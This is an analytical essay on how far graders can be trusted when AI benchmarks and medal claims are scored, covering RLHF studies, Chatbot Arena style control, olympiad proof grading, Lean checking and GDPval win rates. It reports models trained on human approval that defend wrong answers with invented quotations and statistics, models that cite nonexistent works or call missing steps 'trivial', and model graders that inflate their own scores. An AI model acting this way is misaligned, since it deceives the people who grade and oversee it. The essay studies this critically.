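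In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. Their models had seven billion parameters and were far weaker than today's, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In the reading task, a model got a question about a long passage and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), too much to read carefully in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

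Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each task and compared each model before and after RLHF. They trained two versions of the reading model, one using a reward model that had learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other using a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because graders in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

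| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

(The middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

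Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but graders approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. In the first row, graders ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't trying less hard.

The reading model had become better at defending wrong answers. Before training, its arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other. Afterwards they were consistent and used invented quotations and statistics that graders found convincing. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a grader wrote.

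A change like this could greatly inflate a headline claim. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly, and graders accept 90% of its correct answers. If they also accept 41% of its wrong answers, it scores about 66%. If they instead accept 65% of its wrong answers, it scores about 78%, although it is no more accurate.

### Was the training realistic?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the software cut each story so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, while the reward model could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

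Chandna and colleagues then reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models enough of the story and switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, which they prompted to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas in the original setup it had fallen as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompt also made a difference. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human grading.

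In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original authors argue that cutting long texts is common in training. They say they withheld the story to imitate graders who don't have time to check long documents.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. But it doesn't change the finding that graders accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. A model that became persuasive for any other reason could mislead graders in the same way.

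Polished language can mislead experts too, at least on a first reading. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on writing legal judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The expert jury at first thought the judgments looked legally valid. On closer examination, it found that none was at once consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions, and that some cited laws that don't exist. A grader with hundreds of answers to read may not have time to examine each one that closely.

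### Adjusting public rankings for style

On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings. In August 2024, its operators introduced "style control", which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and adjusts the ratings accordingly. In simplified form, the method that LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes is:

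$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' ratings, $z$ is the difference in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ is how much that difference affects votes. For length, $z$ is based on the difference between the two lengths, divided by their sum, so an extra 20 words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The full version has similar terms for headers, lists and bold text.

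Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. If one unit of $z$ is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by that amount wins about 56% of votes against one from an equally rated model.

| Model | Rank before style control | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
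| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The top two models kept their places after the adjustment, but five of the 20 listed moved by five places or more. Many models were tied or nearly tied, including five that shared sixth place before the adjustment, so these jumps can make the changes in rating look larger than they were.

Model graders can be corrected in a similar way. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates which answer a model grader would prefer if both were equally long. This correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests the model grader had favoured length more than human voters did.

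Style control can also take away credit that a model deserves. As LMSYS notes, working through a reasoning question step by step can make an answer both longer and better. If good models write longer answers for this reason, the adjustment may treat part of their ability as style.

Adjustment can also miss things, because it covers only the features that researchers choose to measure. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and emotional tone to the features adjusted for in Chatbot Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' preferences, adjusts for whether an answer has citations, although citations may be a good reason to prefer an answer.

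Recent rankings haven't settled how much of the effect is bias. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a comparison of ten models, the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating was 0.78 before style control and 0.72 after. Either the better models write more or the adjustment is incomplete. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French ranking, the models with the most formatting lost the most from style control (a correlation of −0.98), but this is nearly automatic because the method subtracts more from models that use more formatting. The study concludes that votes alone can't separate a bias towards presentation from a preference for clearer answers.

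An experiment that changes the length of answers should give better evidence, but it is hard to change length without changing content. In the original comparisons for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. Graders chose the answer designed to be better only 66.9% of the time, so they weren't simply picking the longer one. The researchers then generated longer versions of the weaker answers and had 12 graders judge 300 of the pairs again. They caution that this still can't isolate a length bias, because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis.

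## Who graded the AI olympiad proofs, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Grading mathematical proofs depends less on taste than grading essays or medical advice. A complete and correct proof deserves full marks regardless of style, so graders mainly have to decide whether a proof is complete and correct, and how many marks to deduct if it isn't. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has an elaborate procedure for this. How far to trust an AI medal claim depends partly on how much of that procedure the graders of the model's proofs followed.

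### How the IMO scores a proof

Contestants can earn up to seven points, in whole numbers, on each of the six problems. Before the contest, a team under the Chief Coordinator writes a marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem. The jury, mainly the national team leaders, then approves it. According to the IMO's *Regulations*, each team's leader and deputy assess their own students' proofs, while graders called coordinators assess the same proofs independently. The two sides then meet to agree on a score. If they can't, the dispute goes to the "problem captain" responsible for that problem, then to the Chief Coordinator and finally to the jury.

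*IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), a blog post by a coordinator from both years, explains that during grading, team leaders make the best honest case for their students while coordinators try to treat every team alike. Instead of the host country's coordinators, the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem grade the host's team. The regulations don't cover AI entries.

Coordinators have to write the marking scheme before they see any students' proofs. In 2024 vEnhance's team spent most of a day on the first draft of the scheme for a problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters. The team worked out what every correct strategy had to look like, which made surprises less likely. Most solutions earned 0, 1 or 7 points.

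In 2025 vEnhance graded problem 3, which was about functions on whole numbers. The coordinators argued at length about a deduction that apparently never came up, and didn't plan for some mistakes that did, such as a construction that failed at a single value. The marking scheme was harsh, and vEnhance several times had to call over the problem captain to assure a leader that it was that strict. Even so, vEnhance thought problem 3 was the cleanest to grade that year.

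### What a gap costs

The IMO keeps its marking schemes confidential, but in *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) published a marking scheme they had written for a problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Contestants must prove that, for any positive whole numbers $k$ and $d$, every digit of $n^k$ in base $2n$ is greater than $d$ when $n$ is odd and large enough. For example, if $k$ is 2 and $n$ is 9, then $n^k$ is 81, which is 4 eighteens and 9 units, so its digits in base 18 are 4 and 9.

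A standard proof numbers the digits from the right, starting at 0, and shows that digit $i$ is at least $n/2^i$, rounded down. This bound gets weaker as $i$ increases, so the proof also needs a limit on the number of digits. If there are at most $k$ digits, the weakest bound is $n/2^{k-1}$, rounded down, so every digit exceeds $d$ for any odd $n$ above $2^{k-1}(d+1)$.

The scheme gives one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound and one for choosing how large $n$ must be. The last point requires proving that $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits, which takes one line because $n^k$ is smaller than $(2n)^k$. A contestant who omits this line as obvious gets 6 out of 7. A grader without the scheme could easily give the same proof a 7, because the missing fact is true and almost trivial.

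One point can decide a medal. In 2026, contestants needed 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). One member of the British team won gold with 29, including one point on problem 6. Three others won bronze with 22, one point short of silver. Of the team's 36 scores on individual problems, 34 were 0, 1 or 7.

### Two gold-medal claims in July 2025

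Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported 35 points at the 2025 IMO, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. According to vEnhance, 45 human contestants had the same total. The gold cutoff was 35, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have dropped either company to silver.

IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, and Luong and Lockhart write that the coordinators used the same criteria as for students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and said the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI instead recruited three former IMO medallists to grade its proofs. They knew the contest well, but OpenAI had chosen them, and the official marking schemes weren't public.

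Joseph Myers raised this problem in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) about two and a half weeks before the contest. Myers assumed that a proper comparison with human scores would require the same marking schemes. Developers who wanted such a comparison should therefore have asked the organisers to let some coordinators grade the AI proofs after grading students' work on the same problems.

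Not having the scheme matters only if a proof has a gap or a mistake, because no reasonable scheme takes points off a complete proof. But with five proofs and no points to spare, even a small risk on each adds up. Suppose there is a 5% chance that official coordinators would have taken a point off any one proof that the medallists passed. If the five risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one point, and with it the gold, is

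$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

If each proof carries a 1% risk, the overall risk is about 5%. Both percentages are invented, because nobody has published an official regrading of OpenAI's proofs.

OpenAI put its proofs online, as Google DeepMind did, so anyone can look for a gap. This is a much better safeguard than publishing an essay would be, because a reader who finds a false step can point to the line, and other mathematicians can confirm the error without knowing the marking scheme. Some readers who worked through several of OpenAI's proofs found them valid, though oddly written and repetitive. But they couldn't know whether coordinators would have taken a point off for a step that the model treated as obvious. The evidence that OpenAI's model solved five problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would have scored exactly 35.

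### What "officially graded" covers

Google DeepMind's claim rests on the better grading, but people at the contest have questioned how official that grading was. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer who helped with problem setting and grading, disputes that any AI solutions were "officially graded". Another account, which doesn't name the companies, says representatives of AI companies carried laptops around the closing party and asked coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot.

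A coordinator who has just read a hundred students' attempts at a problem is unusually well placed to judge another, even at a party. But a quick reading at a party doesn't involve the second coordinator and the problem captain, who help keep scores consistent. Their absence would matter little for a clean, complete proof, but much more if a step were doubtful. Dolinar's public confirmation is good evidence that Google DeepMind's five proofs were correct, whatever the exact grading procedure was.

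OpenAI announced its results right after the closing ceremony, while Google DeepMind waited until the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had waited because the IMO Board wanted independent experts to verify the results first and students to get their share of the attention.

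Even the most careful grading covers only the proofs. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Dolinar said the IMO couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used, whether any humans were involved and whether the results could be reproduced. Luong and Lockhart disclose that their model could draw on a collection of good solutions to other problems and was given general hints for IMO problems. These conditions affect how fairly the models can be compared with human medalists, but not whether their proofs are correct.

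Publicly available models did far worse on the same problems. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built on newly released competitions, reports scores below 40%, or less than 17 points. According to vEnhance, Problem 3 was the only one that any public model solved consistently. Stricter grading couldn't plausibly explain a gap of more than 18 points, so most of it must reflect the models and how the companies ran them.

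vEnhance thinks medal comparisons between humans and computers are more distracting than helpful. The first five problems in 2025 were all unusually accessible, while the sixth was brutal, so a wide range of abilities would have led to the same 35 points. Perfect grading wouldn't have changed that.

### Perfect scores and a cheap gold in 2026

A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), reported perfect scores of 42, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42. Xiaohongshu said that AI companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam, that they had a time limit, and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. If that is right, its 42 has the same kind of support as Google DeepMind's 35. The article doesn't say who graded Huawei's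 solutions.

Other people ran their own tests. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four models, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, Kimi K3's best score was 35. The two tests used separate runs, so Kimi K3 may have written better proofs for Das, and the seven-point gap can't show how much the graders differed, if at all.

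The "gold" in Cline's title is much more fragile than a perfect score. DeepSeek V4 Flash earned 30 points, one more than it needed:

| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 |
| British contestant on the gold boundary | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 29 |

The model solved three problems completely and got nine points of partial credit on the other three, for a total of 30. Two other models in Cline's test also scored 30 with nine points of partial credit. If Cline's grading of the first model's three incomplete proofs was too generous by two points in total, its score drops to 28, which earns a silver medal. Middling scores seem rare under the official schemes. Only two of the British team's 36 scores were between 2 and 6, and neither belonged to the contestant in the table.

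Cline lists each model's "best score". If a model has several attempts, the best is likely to be one where the model was lucky, the grading was generous, or both. A perfect score can also be too generous, but only if a grader misses a real gap, whereas partial credit requires a judgment about every incomplete proof.

### Human graders on the US olympiad

*Proof or Bluff?*, by Petrov and colleagues, tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO before any of these claims were made. Each model tried every problem four times, producing 264 solutions. The four graders had either competed for their country at the IMO or reached the final stage of selection for a national team. Each graded three problems, so two people scored every solution independently. They first practised on three problems from the previous year and cleared up some misunderstandings.

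The USAMO doesn't publish its marking schemes either. The graders wrote their own, using solutions from an online forum that they had checked for correctness. They also gave credit for valid approaches that the schemes didn't cover. The models' scores are therefore not strictly comparable with those of human contestants, as Myers also cautioned about *MathArena*'s USAMO grading.

The best of the 11 models, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven averaged 2.0 or less. Only one of those seven models' 168 solutions earned full marks. By 2026 models had far surpassed these results, which are now of interest mainly for how they were graded.

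Petrov and colleagues report only scores averaged over both graders, which don't directly show how often the two agreed but can reveal some disagreements. Each average combines eight scores, from two graders on four attempts. If the graders gave whole points, as the published scheme suggests, and agreed on all four attempts, the average would end in .00, .25, .50 or .75. OpenAI's o3 averaged 4.4 on problem 4. With whole-point scores, the unrounded average must be 4.375, so the graders must have disagreed on at least one attempt.

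The same reasoning applied to every model and problem gives limits on their agreement:

| What the averages imply | Combinations of model and problem | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders gave 0 to every attempt | 39 | 156 |
| Both graders gave 7 to every attempt | 1 | 4 |
| The graders disagreed at least once | 5 | At least 5 of 20 |
| Can't tell | 21 | 84 |

The two graders therefore agreed exactly on at least 160 of the 264 solutions (61%) and at most 259 (98%). Nearly all of the 160 certain agreements are on solutions that scored zero. The graders may still disagree about nearly complete proofs, which decide medals. For a claim like OpenAI's, it would be useful to know how often one expert gives a 7 and another gives less.

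Blinding was also incomplete. Petrov and colleagues anonymised the first six models' solutions, but they later added five more models, including the top four, and the graders partly knew where those solutions came from. The graders' expectations could have raised or lowered the top four's scores a little, but they can't plausibly explain why those models averaged 8.0 to 12.6 points when no other model averaged more than 2.0. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 got full marks from both graders on all four of its attempts at problem 1.

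### Why not let a model grade the proofs?

Petrov and colleagues also tried three models as graders, giving each the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded proof. Two of them, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, graded far too high. The human graders gave o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5.

A third model grader, OpenAI's o4-mini, came closer to the human scores but seemed to favour OpenAI's models. Based on the published totals, its scores averaged about 8.5 points above the human graders' for the four OpenAI models and about 2.8 points above for the other seven. This difference may reflect a bias towards its own model family, or it may reflect writing style. Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini and o1-pro generally wrote clear, logically organised solutions, while some other models' solutions were chaotic. A model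 grader that gave marks for clarity as if it were correctness would produce a similar pattern.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested newer LLM graders on expert-graded solutions to the same six USAMO problems. They say that checking olympiad proofs still relies mainly on expert inspection, which is expensive at scale. They also built a system that generates convincing but flawed proofs, because a grader that can recognise good proofs may still miss a well-hidden error.

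Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the solutions in *Proof or Bluff?* almost always included a claim of success, so that claim gave graders little help. A common fault was generalizing from a few small cases without proof. Some models' proofs, particularly o3-mini's, also skipped crucial steps by labeling them "trivial". Human writers often use that word for a step they have checked and found easy, but in these proofs it could stand in for a missing argument.

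### Proofs without a known solution

Olympiad graders check proofs for problems that have already been solved. The graders of *Proof or Bluff?* had correct solutions and knew which steps were difficult. A specialist checking a proof of a new research result has no official solution to compare it with and no list of likely mistakes. According to Scientific American, a research problem can take nine years to solve, while olympiad contestants get nine hours for the whole contest.

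In all four of its attempts at problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that Petrov and colleagues couldn't find. This is an obvious warning sign in an olympiad, because contestants seldom need to cite obscure papers. But research proofs routinely cite earlier results, so a specialist has to check that each cited theorem exists and establishes what the proof needs.

The share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends on how good the model is as well as on the graders. Suppose half of a model's research proofs are wrong, and a specialist accepts every correct proof but misses the error in 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 proofs, the specialist accepts 50 that are correct and 10 that are wrong, so about 17% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If a second specialist must also approve each proof and misses errors independently at the same rate, only two wrong proofs remain, about 4% of those accepted.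 In practice, the second specialist will probably help less, because an error that is hard for one expert to see is often hard for another.

A score out of seven is also much less informative in research. Deducting one point was reasonable in the USAMO example because the missing line was easy to supply, but a line missing from an attempt to prove a new theorem may contain the whole difficulty of the problem.

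### Letting a computer check the proof

Formal proof checking uses software instead of a human grader to determine whether a proof is correct. A person or a model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and the software checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already checked. The result doesn't depend on how harsh or tired a grader is, or on how confident the proof sounds or how long it is.

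Google DeepMind used this approach at the 2024 IMO, where its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems solved four problems and scored 28 points. Experts first translated the problems into formal languages, and the systems then computed for two to three days. In 2025 the company's model worked in ordinary mathematical language within the 4.5-hour limit. This brought the conditions closer to those students face, but meant that people once again had to judge the proofs.

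A checker gives no partial credit. Petrov and colleagues object that it can reject an otherwise valid proof over a minor error, which they consider too harsh on mostly correct reasoning. Without partial credit, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have scored only 21 in Cline's test, from its three complete solutions, and won bronze instead of gold.

People also still have to confirm that the formal statement says what the original problem says. Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO asks for every positive whole number $k$ that makes

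$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^{k}$$

a whole number for every positive whole number $n$. The correct answer is all even $k$. With $k = 1$ and $n = 2$, for example, the expression is $(1+2+1)/3 = 4/3$, so $k = 1$ fails.

In Lean, however, division between natural numbers rounds down, so 4 divided by 3 is 1. If someone translates the problem using that kind of division, the result is always a whole number, and Lean will accept a proof that every $k$ works. The proof would be valid, but for a different, trivial problem. A faithful translation would require $n+1$ to divide the sum exactly.

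The words "determine all $k$" create another difficulty. If the formal version accepts any description of the answer, a model could answer "all $k$ for which the expression is always a whole number" and prove that this is correct without solving the problem. A person has to require an explicit answer, such as "the even numbers", before the proof counts as a solution.

Some subjects are harder to translate into Lean than others. In June 2025, a participant in the Lean community's discussion noted that some geometry problems might need workarounds because Lean's mathematical library lacked the necessary definitions, though it had more of them than a year earlier. A person must also check each workaround. Still, comparing a short formal statement with the original problem is usually much less work than looking for an error in several pages of proof, as long as the checker understands both the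 mathematics and Lean's definitions.

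## What does a win rate against professionals show?

Most professional work can't be marked simply right or wrong. Two accountants can prepare different budgets for the same client without either being wrong, and whoever writes a rubric would have to decide in advance how to grade every such choice. Graders avoid this problem when they only have to choose the better of two pieces of work, and a win rate is calculated from those choices. The best-known example of a win rate against professionals comes from GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025.

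*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own jobs and supplied a finished piece of work, or "deliverable", for each. The paper's results come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, which take a professional nearly seven hours each on average.

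Graders from the same occupation see the task and rank the unlabelled deliverables. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task, and three graders compared each result with the professional's. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. If all 1,980 verdicts were independent, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points. But the nine verdicts on each task share the same question and the same professional's work, so the true standard error could be as high as 3.4 points. For a single occupation, with five tasks, the standard error is between 7 and 22 points, so the paper's win rates by occupation are very rough.

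### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues report that human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. This isn't the share of comparisons on which two graders gave the same verdict. The researchers coded a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders' verdicts $H_1$ and $H_2$, they calculated

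$$\text{agreement} = \text{average of } \left(1 - |H_1 - H_2|\right)$$

If one grader picks a win and the other a tie, that therefore counts as half an agreement. If graders never used ties, they gave the same verdict 71% of the time. If every disagreement was between a tie and a win or loss, they gave the same verdict 42% of the time. The true figure is somewhere in this range, but the average alone doesn't show where.

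The model grader, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, agreed with people 66% of the time by the same measure, compared with 71% for a second person. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The model grader's margin above 50% was 16 points, about three-quarters of the second person's 21.

### Why random errors don't cancel

When graders give points, random errors tend to cancel. In a win rate they don't. Suppose there are no ties, each comparison has a right answer, and each grader finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong:

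$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.82$$

Now take a model whose work is truly better in 30 of 100 comparisons. Graders wrongly deny it about 5 of those 30 wins, but they also hand it about 12 of the 70 comparisons it should have lost. It ends up with 37 wins. In general, a true win rate $q$ appears as

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The table also shows what would happen if OpenAI took the majority verdict of three graders for each deliverable.

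| True win rate | Average of single verdicts | Majority of three graders |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 17% |
| 30% | 37% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% | 75% |
| 90% | 76% | 83% |

Random grading error pulls every win rate towards 50%, making weak models look better than they are and strong ones look worse. It also makes progress look smaller: a model whose true win rate rises from 10% to 30% appears to go from 24% to 37%. Averaging more verdicts makes the result more precise but does not reduce this distortion, while taking a majority vote removes about half of it.

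A second set of judgments fits the 71% agreement rate well. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and the experts judged GPT-5's work better in 23% of their ratings. We would expect about the same from the agreement rate. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so ignoring ties it lost 61%. If two graders contradict each other 29% of the time, the first sides against GPT-5 in half of those cases, or 14.5% of all comparisons, which is about 24% of its losses. The match may be partly luck, because the rating categories referred to "the model completion", so the second group of experts apparently knew which deliverable was the model's.

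### Where the calculation breaks down

According to the formula, a model that always deserved to lose would still win about 18% of comparisons, but GPT-4o won only 12.5%. Ties could explain some of this, but the main problem is probably the formula's assumption that all comparisons are equally hard. Graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. The formula therefore exaggerates the distortion at the extremes and is unsuitable for correcting published scores.

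It also assumes that one deliverable is always better. Suppose instead that graders are unanimous on 42% of comparisons, and that professionals split evenly on the other 58% because the two pieces are so closely matched. Two graders would again agree 71% of the time, but neither would be making a mistake. A win rate of 37% would then correctly measure how often a professional prefers the model's work.

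Three graders per deliverable aren't enough to tell whether graders make mistakes 18% of the time on every comparison or whether the comparisons are a mixture of clear cases and toss-ups, because about 57% of trios would be unanimous either way. With ten graders, the difference would be easy to see. Most votes would be close to 8–2 in the first case, while in the second many would be 10–0 and many others close to 5–5.

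Counting ties as successes in a headline claim causes a different problem. Suppose a model and a professional are equally good and graders call 20% of comparisons a tie. Each wins 40% of the time, so each "wins or ties" 60% of the time. Equal performance therefore scores above 50% whenever there are ties. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes GDPval results, shows wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. Reporting both figures easily avoids the confusion.

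Biases that graders share don't lower their agreement. If a model should win 40 of 100 comparisons, but attractive formatting leads every grader to prefer its answer in 10 others, its measured win rate is 50% instead of 40%.

### Em dashes and spreadsheets

OpenAI removed model names from the files but didn't change their style or content, so the blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. They don't report asking graders to guess which work came from a model.

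Claude did best on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Claude's strength was in appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude's lead may reflect presentation rather than substance, or the difference between formats may come from the occupations involved, since the text tasks came from different occupations than the tasks with spreadsheets and slides. The models also had different tools. OpenAI ran Claude through Claude's consumer interface to use its file-creation feature, while OpenAI's own models had web search and a code interpreter.

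An experiment with GPT-5 gives more direct evidence that presentation matters. The researchers prompted it to convert its files to images and check them for errors before submitting. This eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The gain may have been deserved, since a client would also object to black squares in a report, but it is little evidence that GPT-5 had become better at the underlying analysis.

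### Who graded the latest scores?

Reported scores rose quickly after the first paper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* attributed a score of 70.9% to "expert human judges". On a conference poster also titled *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) put the best result at roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* then reported 83.0%, and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% in April, alongside scores for rival models. The GPT‑5.5 announcement doesn't specify whether people or a model did the grading.

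| Model | Wins or ties | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | People |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | People |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | Not stated in the GPT-5.5 announcement |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | Not stated in the GPT-5.5 announcement |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Not stated in the GPT-5.5 announcement |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Not stated in the GPT-5.5 announcement |

People may well have graded all of them. OpenAI wrote in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that its model grader wasn't yet reliable enough to replace experts. But it matters which graders OpenAI used in 2026, because the original model grader agreed with people least often on the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favour their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the model grader couldn't handle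 those 12 reliably.

The choice of tasks could easily explain the 1.9-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If OpenAI used the same 220 tasks, the standard error on each score could be as high as about 2.5 points. The gap between 70.9% and 83.0% is too large to explain easily this way.

OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) pointed out in October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page cites other tests, such as AutomationBench. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA, but the company's main index now uses its own test of office work, AA-Briefcase. AA-Briefcase combines pairwise comparisons into a rating, which is useful for ranking models but doesn't by itself show how any of them compares with a professional.

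### Better than a professional, but good enough?

A win rate doesn't show whether the winning work was good enough to use, or how bad the losing work was. When the second group of experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a rating for errors such as a wrong diagnosis. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, about 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use, including nearly 2% that were potentially dangerous. Another model could have the same win rate but make twice as many dangerous mistakes.

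GDPval tasks also come with complete instructions, and models get one attempt with no chance to ask questions. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing context, GPT-5 did worse. GPT-5 and the other models also scored higher on tasks of under two hours than on longer ones.

Tests with a fixed standard have produced much less favorable results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office and that none met the standard it expects of employees. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of difficult work in fields such as chip design and law, on which the best model scores 12%. In March, The Next Web (2026) contrasted GPT-5.4's GDPval result with its result on APEX-Agents, a test of longer projects. GPT-5.4 ranked first on that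 test, but even the best results after eight tries were around 40%. These results are compatible with a win rate of 85%, because the tasks are different and a model can beat one professional's single draft without meeting an employer's requirements.

A win rate also depends on which professionals the model is compared with. Each GDPval task has one human deliverable, which is easier to beat if it is hurried or mediocre. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) compared the GLM 5.2 model with experts who worked alone and with experts who used AI on the same 220 tasks. The model matched or beat the AI-assisted experts only about half as often as it did the experts who worked alone. The grader was another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. With so few comparisons, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%.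 Even so, if most professionals now use AI, the standard for being "as good as a professional" will keep changing.

### One analyst's answer as the key

In a pairwise comparison, a model can win with work that looks nothing like the professional's. Many other benchmarks treat one expert's work as a reference answer and deduct points for any departure from it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the reference-answer method in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* by using it to grade experts' work.

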